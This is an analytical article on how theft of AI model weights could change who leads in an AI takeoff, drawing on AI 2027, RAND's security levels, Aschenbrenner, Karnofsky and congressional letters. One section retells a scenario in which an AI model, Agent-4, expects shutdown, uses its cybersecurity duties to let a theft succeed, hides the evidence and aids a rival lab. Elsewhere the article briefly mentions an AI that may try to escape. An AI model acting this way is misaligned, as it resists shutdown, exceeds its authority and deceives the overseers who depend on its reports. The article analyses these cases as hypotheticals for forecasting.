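# Theft of AI model weights in takeoff scenarios, and what it does to the leader's lead

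## What model weights are, and how stealing them could change who leads

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Weight theft means copying the weights without the developer's permission. The developer still has its own copy but is no longer the only one that can use the model.

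Forecasters are most interested in weight theft during takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capability rises much faster than before. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, a scenario in which China steals the best model of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in early 2027. OpenBrain would lose some customers if the stolen model were only a good chatbot. Losing a model that can do AI research is more serious, because the rival can use thousands of copies to help build its next model.

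### From training run to file

In pretraining, developers train a model on roughly an internet's worth of text, using software that repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions and to succeed at tasks such as coding problems. Inference is running the trained model to get answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. A thief takes a checkpoint, which is the weights as saved at one moment of training.

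Training a model is expensive, mainly because of the processing power, or compute, it uses. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Takeoff forecasts involve much larger sums. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain compute costs of $40 billion for 2026, though that covers all of the company's computing, not just one model.

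The money spent on training pays for a search for good values for the weights. For GPT-4, that search took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics chip running for a year), but anyone with a copy of the weights can skip it. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights fill two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Nevo and colleagues name only two other things a thief needs to use a model without restrictions. One is compute for inference, which they put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The other is the architecture, meaning the model's structure before training, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights.

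The half-cent figure applies to asking a stolen model questions, but it is misleading for a takeoff. OpenBrain at one point runs 200,000 copies of a model in parallel, and a state that wants a research workforce of that size needs very large datacenters however it got the weights.

A thief who has the file still lacks most of what produced it:

- The chips. A theft does nothing to a country's compute share, the fraction of the world's AI-relevant computing power that it controls.
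- The staff, including whatever they know about experiments that failed.
- The training data and the training environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pays billions of dollars to people who record themselves solving long problems. A thief can run the stolen model without any of this but will miss it when training a successor.
- The code for training models and for running them efficiently, along with the developer's algorithmic secrets, its unpublished methods for building better ones.
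- Later checkpoints. OpenBrain updates its model's weights every day, so a stolen copy is out of date by the next morning, though at first only slightly.

Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, that a thief can learn the architecture from the weights but little else about how the developer made the model. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, though, the thief might get some of the methods by prompting it. He also says that an attacker good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already. If that is right, stealing the weights without the secrets is a rather artificial case, and it matters whether a forecaster attributes the thief's later progress to the weights or to the secrets.

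The two kinds of loot do different things. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, point out that stolen weights give a capability that the thief can deploy at once, with no further research. A stolen method gives the capacity to build models, generation after generation, provided the thief has the compute, data and engineers to apply it. They differ in size as well. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, sets about 2 terabytes of weights against 1 kilobyte of valuable secrets a month. (He describes the second as around a million times smaller. His own figures make it about two billion.)

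### Measuring a lead when research speeds up

Saying that a developer is "six months behind" is clear enough while all developers move at about the same speed. In a takeoff the speed changes, and forecasters need a way to measure the change. *AI 2027* uses the AI R&D progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means a developer makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take to run, so a model that writes code a hundred times faster than a person gives a multiplier far below 100.

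The multiplier covers only algorithms. The other source of AI progress is more and better chips, which account for about half of it in *AI 2027*, and AI researchers do not make chips arrive sooner. So when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, its total progress is only about five times as fast as before, because half of it speeds up tenfold and the other half stays at the old speed. With a multiplier of 25, total progress is about 13 times as fast.

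When the pace of AI research changes, a follower's distance from the leader needs two measures. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Capability gap is how much progress separates them, measured in months of human-only research. If the leader's speed is steady, the gap is the lag multiplied by that speed. For example, a follower two months behind a leader moving at 25 times the human-only pace has a capability gap of 50 months.

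Calendar lag and capability gap can therefore move in opposite directions. For example, a country might start six months behind a leader moving at normal speed. If a year later it is two months behind and the leader is moving at 25 times normal speed, its calendar lag has fallen by two-thirds, but its capability gap has grown from six months of normal-speed progress to fifty.

The lag can shrink while the gap widens, even without any theft. Suppose the leader now moves at 25 times normal speed and the follower at 10, the multipliers that *AI 2027* gives the United States and China in August 2027. In one month the leader adds 25 months of progress and the follower adds 10, so the gap widens by 15. But suppose the leader was moving at only 5 times normal speed when it covered the ground the follower is crossing now. Those ten months of progress took the leader two months and take the follower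 one, so the lag shrinks by a month. The follower is then catching up in calendar time, even though its best models are falling further behind the leader's when compared on the same day. A government should look at the lag if it wants to know how soon its rival will have a particular dangerous capability, and at the gap if it wants to know how an open contest would go today.

The 50-month figure counts only algorithmic progress; with chips included, it is nearer 26. It also assumes that the leader moved at 25 times normal speed for the whole two months. OpenBrain's multiplier climbs from 10 to 25 between June and August, so the algorithmic gap is between 20 and 50 months. The multiplier also measures relative speed and doesn't measure how much is left to discover. *AI 2027* gives the example of a multiplier of 100. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been halving every year,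 it would now halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research ran into diminishing returns and physical limits. The leader would then have used up five to ten years of ordinary progress in 18 to 37 days. After that it would stop pulling away, and a follower a short calendar time behind could soon close the gap.

That last caution matters more as the multipliers rise. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assigns a multiplier of 25 to an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, 250 to one that is vastly better than they are, and 2,000 to a full superintelligence. At 250, a two-month lag would amount to more than forty years of algorithmic progress, assuming that much progress remains to be made. These multipliers are the forecasters' estimates, and they have since reworked the model behind them. A note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* points readers to a new timelines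 and takeoff model dated 31 December 2025. Whatever the right multipliers turn out to be, the gap can still be calculated by multiplying them by the lag.

A lead reset is a theft that cuts the calendar lag to little more than the time the thief needs to put the stolen model to work. The remaining capability gap can be large or small, depending on how fast the leader is progressing. If the thief needs three weeks to get the model running, a leader moving at normal speed will be three weeks ahead when the thief is ready. A leader moving at 25 times normal speed will be ahead by 75 weeks' worth of normal progress.

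### RAND's five security levels

Whether a theft succeeds depends on who is attacking and how well the developer guards the weights. Forecasters mostly describe this with a scale from Nevo and colleagues that runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attack that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough scale of such an attack |
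| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state |
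| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built up over decades |

SL4 and SL5 matter most for theft by a rival state. A system at SL3 can probably hold off criminals and disgruntled employees, but the definition of SL3 doesn't cover attacks by an intelligence agency. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. They reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of priorities, and the leading AI model in the middle of a takeoff would presumably be one. Even the definition of SL5 is hedged. A system at the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary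 measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

The scale rests on expert judgment from interviews with 32 people in government, the security industry and AI companies. They agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the levels that takeoff forecasts rely on most are also the least certain. The original definitions also don't specify how long a system must withstand attack. For his own forecast, Dean counts a developer as being at a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the corresponding kind of attacker to take its best model's weights in under two months. He scores the protection of weights and the protection of secrets separately, since a company can be good at one and poor at the other.

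### Where the forecasts part

Forecasters disagree about when a theft would happen, what it would transfer, and whether the thief could keep pace afterward.

The timing of a theft matters because models keep getting more capable, but security may improve too, so a thief that waits for a stronger model may be unable to steal it. In *AI 2027*, a copy of OpenBrain's early-2026 model would speed up China's research by nearly 50%, while that model's successor triples OpenBrain's own rate of algorithmic progress by January 2027.

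The value of a stolen copy depends on what the thief could have had anyway. Banerjee argues both sides. If the leader has an unreleased model with a progress multiplier of 5, a country that steals it could speed up its own research to match and might leapfrog the leader. But if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind the best, stolen weights add little. The first case looks more like a takeoff, since a company with a model that accelerates research has good reason to keep it in-house. Even then, a country with less compute than the leader would probably get a smaller multiplier from the same model, because the multiplier includes the time that experiments take, and experiments need chips.

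There is disagreement about whether the thief can keep pace with the leader. After the theft, the leader keeps improving its model, while the thief has to improve the stolen copy with its own chips, staff and data.

One of the two main positions is that a model that can do AI research makes up most of a lead, so a leader that cannot protect its weights cannot stay ahead for long. The other is that a stolen checkpoint is soon outdated, and that the race is decided by compute, algorithmic secrets or imitation, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). *AI 2027* combines elements of both, since the theft in its scenario shortens China's lag but leaves OpenBrain in front.

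## AI 2027: a theft that shortens the lag but leaves the leader ahead

Kokotajlo and his coauthors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, when nearly all of its story was still a forecast. They drew on trend extrapolations, feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out what companies and governments might do. *AI 2027* spends only a few paragraphs on the theft, but it gives compute shares and lags for both sides before and after, making it the most detailed published account of what stealing a model might do to an AI race.

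### DeepCent before the theft

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026. It smuggles in banned Taiwanese chips, buys older ones and makes its own, which are about three years behind the best. The models of DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind, so they are not clearly ahead of DeepCent.

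China's leadership then commits to the race and starts to nationalize AI research. Companies begin to share algorithmic insights, datasets and chips in a collective that DeepCent leads. The collective already uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to one huge site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

Pooling makes better use of the chips China has, but DeepCent is also behind in software. Its models are weaker than OpenBrain's, so they speed up its research less. Dean puts the progress multiplier in December 2026 at 2 for OpenBrain and 1.5 for DeepCent. The faster company gets better models sooner, and those models make it faster still. According to a short summary on the AI 2027 website, China steals the weights because it is falling behind in software.

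In AI 2027, Chinese spies already steal algorithmic secrets constantly, but the model weights are a far larger file and harder to get. China's cyber force thinks it can steal them with the spies' help, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders decide to wait for a better model rather than take Agent-1 now, even though OpenBrain may guard the later model better.

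### February 2027

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at judging which experiments are worth doing. Agent-2 can triple OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress, while the latest version of Agent-1 could double it. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, partly because the model has dangerous capabilities and partly because the company wants to concentrate on its own research. A small group of staff and a few dozen US officials know what the model can do, as do the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years.

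In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government, whose officials are most interested in its hacking ability. The President puts off any major step and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract, but China steals the weights before these make any difference. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an odd transfer, with unmistakable signs of a state operation, and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. The US government then adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team and retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do no serious immediate damage.

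In the story, America learns almost immediately that it no longer has Agent-2 to itself. In his supplement, Dean is slightly less optimistic and expects the government to find out within a month. Either way, OpenBrain does not misjudge its lead for long.

### Two months behind by August

DeepCent first has to get Agent-2 running efficiently so that the model can speed up Chinese research. For the moment, DeepCent has a model very close to the best in the world.

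About a month after the theft, the copy of Agent-2 that China stole is a generation old. In March OpenBrain has three huge datacenters full of Agent-2 copies producing training data, and two more updating the weights. Thousands of other copies do research, and the company makes two large algorithmic advances. The first lets a model pass long strings of numbers back to itself as it reasons, which carry far more information than written text. The second is a training loop in which OpenBrain lets the model spend a lot of compute on a problem to get a better answer than it would normally give, trains a new version to reach that answer with little compute, and repeats. The result is Agent-3, which codes better than any human and much faster.

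OpenBrain keeps accelerating through the summer. Its multiplier climbs from 10 in June to 25 in August.

By August, DeepCent has tested, deployed and further trained the stolen model. "AI 2027" puts DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain and says it is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit." Half is a round figure, since DeepCent's multiplier of 10 is nearer two-fifths of OpenBrain's 25. China has 10% of the world's compute, almost all of it now used by DeepCent. OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%.

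DeepCent has also had help from a spy, who remained at OpenBrain until August and passed on details of Agent-3's capabilities and design, along with plans for its successor, Agent-4. Then the Americans, who have begun wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, catch the spy. From that point DeepCent has to train its own models. The US has also tightened its chip export restrictions, and AI 2027 predicts that the gap will widen.

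The stolen weights alone don't explain the two-month lag in August. If DeepCent had simply kept running the model it stole in February, it would have been six months behind again by August, as it was before the theft. It made up the other four months through what it did with Agent-2 and what its last spy told it. AI 2027 doesn't separate the two contributions.

A two-month lag is at least roughly consistent with the thief moving at half the leader's speed, because OpenBrain is accelerating. At steady speeds, a thief that started level would be three months behind after six months. Acceleration keeps the calendar lag shorter, even as the capability gap grows.

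The theft also appears to put DeepCent ahead of OpenBrain's American competitors. In July those competitors release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which suggests they are about six months behind OpenBrain, though they may have something better in-house. The race had been among several American companies, with China somewhere in the pack, but it is now between OpenBrain and DeepCent.

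### Why China stays behind

Before the theft, DeepCent was short of chips, so its models were weaker. Weaker models gave its researchers less help, which slowed their research and made the next models weaker too. Stealing Agent-2 interrupts this cycle by giving DeepCent a strong model it couldn't have trained in time, but it doesn't relieve the shortage of chips.

In AI 2027, the shortage of compute matters more as AI takes over research. In June, OpenBrain uses only 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, which write and test code, and 25% on experiments. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking at about 50 times human speed. Yet OpenBrain's research multiplier is only about 50, because it doesn't have enough chips to test all the copies' ideas. If DeepCent stole Agent-4, it would still have only half as many chips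 as OpenBrain for experiments.

Dean's multipliers for the two projects show when the gap reopens. They follow the version of the story in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down.

| Progress multiplier | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's | 75% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

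The theft falls between the first two columns. It takes DeepCent from 1.5 to 4 while OpenBrain goes from 2 to 5, so DeepCent roughly keeps up for a few months. After April, DeepCent quickly falls further behind.

Compute alone can't explain why DeepCent's multiplier falls from 80% of OpenBrain's in April to 20% in December. OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's compute in August, so if the multiplier simply followed the number of chips, DeepCent's would be about half of OpenBrain's. Dean notes that a lead in research speed can compound, which would turn a moderate advantage in chips into a large one in multipliers. Sabotage also accounts for some of the December gap. Dean assumes that American cyberattacks are by then cutting DeepCent's multiplier by 40%. Without them it would be about 330, a third of OpenBrain's rather than a fifth.

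AI 2027 is inconsistent about the size of DeepCent's compute deficit. The short summary on its website gives the Chinese site 10% of the world's compute in 2026 and calls this similar to a single top American company. If DeepCent had as many chips as OpenBrain, it would be hard to see why it should run at half the speed. The full scenario already has OpenBrain well ahead in 2026, with 6 of the world's 38 gigawatts of AI power capacity, and the compute explanation for DeepCent's slower pace depends on that version. The deficit could also grow much larger, because the White House has a contingency plan to take the datacenters of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute to 50% against DeepCent's 10%.

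This is why *AI 2027* sits between the two main positions on weight theft, that only weights matter and that only compute does. Under the first, DeepCent would have drawn level in February and stayed there, while under the second the theft would have changed little and DeepCent would still have been among the other trailing companies that summer. In the story, it gets close enough to frighten Washington but never overtakes OpenBrain. In September and October it is still two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders worry that a pause in work on Agent-4, which their own researchers suspect of working against them, would hand China the lead.

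### Which parts are estimates and which are story

Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is useful even if that hypothesis is unlikely. The authors tried to make the story as plausible as it could be with so much detail. The February 2027 date should therefore be read as a detail of one plausible story rather than as a firm prediction.

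AI 2027 says its forecast is less certain from the start of 2027. Through 2026 it mostly extrapolates trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 AI begins to speed up AI research, and the paper estimates that the year's progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. The theft takes place in February 2027, so the theft and all its consequences fall within the less certain period.

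The compute shares and DeepCent's initial six-month lag are estimates of fairly ordinary things that people can check when the time comes. The multipliers are less firmly grounded, and Dean mostly uses them as inputs to his estimates of hacking ability. He doesn't derive DeepCent's figures from its share of the world's chips.

Dean assumes that a theft succeeds in early 2027 and works out how security would respond. He gives no probability for that theft, though his phrase "we model China succeeding" sounds like the output of a calculation. The polls of security professionals he cites don't provide one either, because they cover related questions, such as whether a state will steal an American model before 2030.

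Other details, such as a copy of Agent-1 noticing the transfer early in the morning, are there because the story needs them. The choice that most affects the forecast is to have China steal only once. One author has since said that a further theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, was very plausible and that leaving it out was "a toss up." Since the choice was that close, I would be wrong to treat the August figures as a firm view of what theft does. With a second theft in July, DeepCent might have been weeks behind in August, with a multiplier much closer to 25.

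AI 2027 also has no version of the story without the theft. Both of its endings branch off in the autumn of 2027, months after China has Agent-2. The scenario does not give DeepCent's position in August had the attempt failed, so readers have to infer the theft's effect on the lag from the before and after figures.

### How the forecast has held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. They found that the quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged over categories of prediction so that compute wouldn't dominate the result. The mean over the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concern compute, is 75%, and the median is 84%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

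In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect training compute and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which would shift the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Their personal median forecasts for full automation of coding were later still, 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

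The theft has no revised date. Stretching the calendar in the same way would move it from February 2027 to about February 2028, or to around the middle of that year with the adjustment. But the Chinese leaders in the story are waiting for a model good enough to be worth their one chance, so the theft should probably move with the arrival of something like Agent-2.

That makes one of the weaker grades especially relevant. AI was speeding up AI research less than AI 2027 had predicted. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, told a reader that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it had not yet seen a randomized trial by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. In that trial, open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. By the end of 2025, the project's estimate of the speedup had risen only to about the level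 it had originally given for the start of the year. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median speedup of two times for coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo take this to mean much less than two for research as a whole, because experiments still have to wait for compute.

If the multipliers arrive late, a theft in early 2027 gains the thief less than it does in the scenario. But the multipliers may not stay low. On one reading of METR's data, the length of coding task that AI could reliably complete was growing almost exactly as AI 2027's central model had predicted. The AI 2027 team also admitted that good measurements of research speedup were scarce.

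According to the grading, the leading American companies were only zero to two months apart, whereas AI 2027 had predicted that OpenBrain would lead by three to nine. In a race that close, a thief has several good models to choose from, and the stolen model isn't the only one of its kind. The grading didn't test the Chinese side of the forecast, because the predictions for 2025 didn't include DeepCent's lag or its share of compute, which enter the story in mid-2026.

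### Later scenarios with a different theft

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) starts from this closer race. The AI Futures Project published the scenario on its blog, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped shape it. Veld keeps the 2027 dates to avoid changing too many things at once, but gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. China steals Agent-2 much as before, then also steals Agent-4 in early October.

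Agent-4 lets the second Chinese theft succeed because its goals conflict with OpenBrain's and it expects the company to shut it down. It does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, so it can allow the theft and hide the evidence, and nobody at OpenBrain finds out. In China, Agent-4 cooperates with DeepCent's own model and gives it many algorithmic insights. By early November, China is ahead for the first time.

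China takes the lead partly because of the theft and partly because the US gives up its own best model. In late October, just as China is learning what it can from a copy of Agent-4, the President orders OpenBrain to shut the model down because officials have concluded from tests that it probably has the wrong goals. The copy also helps DeepCent more than an ordinary checkpoint would, because it readily explains how to build better models. China's lead lasts only about a month. The President transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to one of its American rivals, and by December the US is narrowly in front again. Other governments that adopt leaked copies of Agent-4 also expect the US to pull ahead of them, because it has so much more compute.

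In his comments on the scenario, Kokotajlo doesn't object to the second theft. He finds the geopolitical upheaval and the treaty that follows a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. Veld shows that the outcome of *AI 2027* depends on the number of thefts and whether the victim notices, but the leader's compute still puts it back in front.

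By then Dean had written his own scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, under the name romeo (2025). He wrote it over three Sundays and warns that it isn't very well researched, but he calls it a very central story of how he expects AI to develop. In it, full automation of coding comes in January 2033, and China never steals the leader's weights.

In one branch of the scenario, China wants to steal the weights of the leading American model but has no fast way to do it. Its spies can pass on the exact algorithms and code, but the company trained the model for more than six months on huge amounts of data from its users, and China can't quickly repeat that run. The company guards its development datacenters well. China has already compromised many of the datacenters around the world that serve customers, but the company hasn't put the new model on those yet. Within months the American company has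 a superintelligence. Secure weights keep China out of contention in this branch because it can't repeat the training run before the takeoff.

In the other branch, takeoff is slower and China takes the lead with chips. Its spies hear early about a new method that lets AI systems learn on the job, but several companies in both countries soon have it anyway. Between 2031 and 2034, China increases its production of AI chips eightfold, while the US and its suppliers increase theirs fourfold. A chip that costs an American company $2,500 costs a Chinese one $500. China also has more researchers and puts more AI to work. It reaches superintelligence first, after a period of mutual sabotage. romeo has since become less confident about the chips. After talking to experts, he put the scenario's pace of progress in Chinese chipmaking equipment at about his 30th percentile; it was his median when he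 wrote the scenario.

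## Forecasts in which weight security decides the lead

In *AI 2027*, a theft leaves China two months behind the leader. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a theft at the wrong moment could leave the United States with no lead. He made this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the race to build AI more capable than people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had published a milder version in 2022. Members of Congress from both parties have since taken up the idea.

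### A theft on the eve of automated research

In his essay *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that a rival could match trillions of dollars of investment and decades of work by stealing one file. He compares this to Nazi Germany getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. If anything, the comparison understates his case, because a stolen model, unlike a bomb, could help design its successor.

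He doesn't claim this for every model. He writes that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do little for China, and that weight security did not yet matter very much in 2024. He most fears the theft of an automated AI researcher, a model that can do the work of an AI company's research staff, just before what he calls the intelligence explosion, when such models rapidly build better ones. China could put its copies to work on AI research immediately, even if its own models had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish." The copies would design better models, which would design still better ones, until China had superintelligence.

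Stolen weights are worth much more to a thief if the model can do AI research. Someone who steals GPT-4 still lacks the people and methods needed to build a successor, while an automated researcher can serve as a research staff and try to work out the missing methods. Aschenbrenner doesn't make this argument explicitly, but without it he would have little reason to expect a country far behind to catch up from one theft.

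*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on competition with China, argues that China might win because a government willing to take fewer precautions, whether sensible or excessive, could get through the intelligence explosion faster than the US.

Aschenbrenner thinks it is mistaken, or at least far too risky, to assume that American companies would stay slightly ahead after a theft because they are faster in other ways. If China can build datacenters faster, having equally good models may be enough for it to win. The length of the remaining lead also matters to him, because a lead of one or two years would let the US spend an extra six months during the intelligence explosion making sure its systems were safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to race. He expects Russia, Iran and North Korea to try to steal weights too.

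Aschenbrenner writes that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety. By that standard, the theft in *AI 2027* ends the US lead, but *AI 2027* treats OpenBrain's two months as a lead that has survived. So some of the apparent disagreement about theft is about how long a lead must be to be useful.

### What a cautious leader needs the time for

In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Karnofsky discusses weight security as part of a broader question, what a careful company should do with a lead. A fictional company called Magma realizes that within a year it could build AI powerful enough to transform the world. It probably has between six months and two years before anyone else can deploy something comparable. Magma spends this time on alignment, getting its AI systems to behave as their designers intend. It then uses the safe systems to find and fix security holes, look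 for dangerous AI elsewhere, and do research on more advanced systems. Karnofsky hopes that careful developers can stay ahead of careless ones this way.

A theft could ruin this plan at any stage. If it happens before Magma has aligned its model, the thief can deploy a dangerous system with little further effort. If it happens later, the thief gets one of the systems meant to keep careful developers ahead. Karnofsky therefore makes internal security one of Magma's priorities from the beginning. He wants it to protect against the AI as well as hackers, because a model that isn't yet aligned may try to escape.

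He put the point more strongly in an interview that the careers organization 80,000 Hours included in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He said that in almost every story he can tell of AI going well, nobody malicious steals the weights. A thief can retrain the stolen model, which may undo everything its developer did to make it safe.

But Karnofsky thinks security can help without being perfect. Better protection forces a state to spend more, take more risks and wait longer to steal a model, and "by the time they steal it, you could have a better system." His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that China would gladly pay a billion dollars for a powerful model. Karnofsky replied that difficult operations go wrong, and that a few failed attempts might give the leader enough of an edge. A state that risks getting caught also has to consider how other countries would respond.

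Delaying theft helps even a leader that will eventually lose its model. Suppose a rival steals every new model, but always four months after the leader finishes it. If the leader is moving at 10 times normal speed, it makes 40 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time. The theft that Aschenbrenner fears most is so damaging because the thief gets the newest model without this delay, just before the fastest progress begins.

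Security can also slow the leader down. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 blog post, warns that protection against states would slow both safety and capabilities research a lot. Aschenbrenner argues that this is a good trade, because the country is better off with 90% of its speed than with every advance stolen, but his 10% slowdown is an illustration rather than an estimate. Over a year, a 10% slowdown would set the leader back about five weeks. A 50% slowdown would set it back six months, which is more than the four months by which China's lag shrinks in *AI 2027*. Whether the trade is good therefore depends heavily on how much security slows research. Aschenbrenner also argues for starting early, because a company will lose more speed if it has to introduce extreme measures all at once.

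### The argument reaches Congress

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He warned that China's theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single keystroke, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

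Alexandra Alper reported on the letters for Reuters. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defenses. In the passages Alper quotes, he says the lead could disappear but doesn't explain how China would use the model.

Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, had sent a similar letter to nine AI companies in April. In the text published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the senators call weights "an especially valuable target" for the Chinese Communist Party. They asked each company whether it believes it can robustly secure its weights. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they also asked how many Chinese nationals have privileged access to weights and how that number has changed.

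Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Khanna's committee that the US is in no position to protect its model weights if China decides to steal them, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*. Aschenbrenner is almost as pessimistic about companies acting alone. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China would probably still get the weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them, if getting them were its top priority. The expert thought it would more or less take a government project to bring the chance of theft below 10%.

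People who agree about the danger of theft can still want different policies. Khanna held a hearing in September on a binding US-China agreement to address catastrophic AI risks, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Aschenbrenner considers an early safety treaty fanciful, because in a close race each side would be too tempted to break it. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the US would win.

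### What has to be true

Weight theft decides who leads only if the weights contain most of the leader's advantage, the model can do AI research, and the rival has enough compute to use it and no easier way to get the same result. The three main advocates don't defend all of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Aschenbrenner | Karnofsky | Khanna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the lead is in a file that a rival can copy | Argues for it, but only for advanced models | Argues for it | Asserts it |
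| The model can do AI research | Argues that this makes the theft decisive | Builds it into his scenario | Leaves it unstated |
| The rival has enough compute | Argues for it at length | Assumes it | Assumes it |
| No cheaper route gives the same gain | Partly contradicts it | Doesn't discuss it | Assumes it |

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also ties the danger of theft to AI that does research. It recommends that developers be able to stop both people and AI systems from stealing their critical software if AI becomes able to rapidly improve itself to a catastrophic level.

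Aschenbrenner's main addition to the case is about compute. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he says China's path is to outbuild the US and steal the algorithms. China could already make chips with a 7-nanometer process, the generation Nvidia used for its A100. He estimated that Huawei's 910B was only about two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar.

He thinks even much higher manufacturing costs would not stop China, because manufacturing is a small part of a datacenter's cost. Making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of the selling price, and the chips are 50 to 60% of the cost of the datacenter. Manufacturing the chips is therefore at most about 12% of the total, and tripling that cost would raise the total by at most about a quarter.

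Aschenbrenner expects electricity to be a bigger constraint than chips. The largest training cluster he foresees would cost a trillion dollars and need 100 gigawatts. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the US has in total, while American capacity had hardly grown. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) likewise describes China as a genuine competitor with the necessary talent and energy, though it says China has access to the chips only "for now."

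This part of the argument has two weaknesses. Aschenbrenner himself called it a critical open question how many 7-nanometer chips China could make, and a low cost per chip helps little if China can't make enough of them. Power plants and chip factories also take years to build, whereas he thinks a race through the intelligence explosion could take months. A factory that opens in 2030 won't help China exploit a model it steals in 2027, so China would need to have outbuilt the US before the theft, or at least have enough compute running by then. In *AI 2027*, China has about half as much compute as OpenBrain, which is enough to start a research loop but not to keep up.

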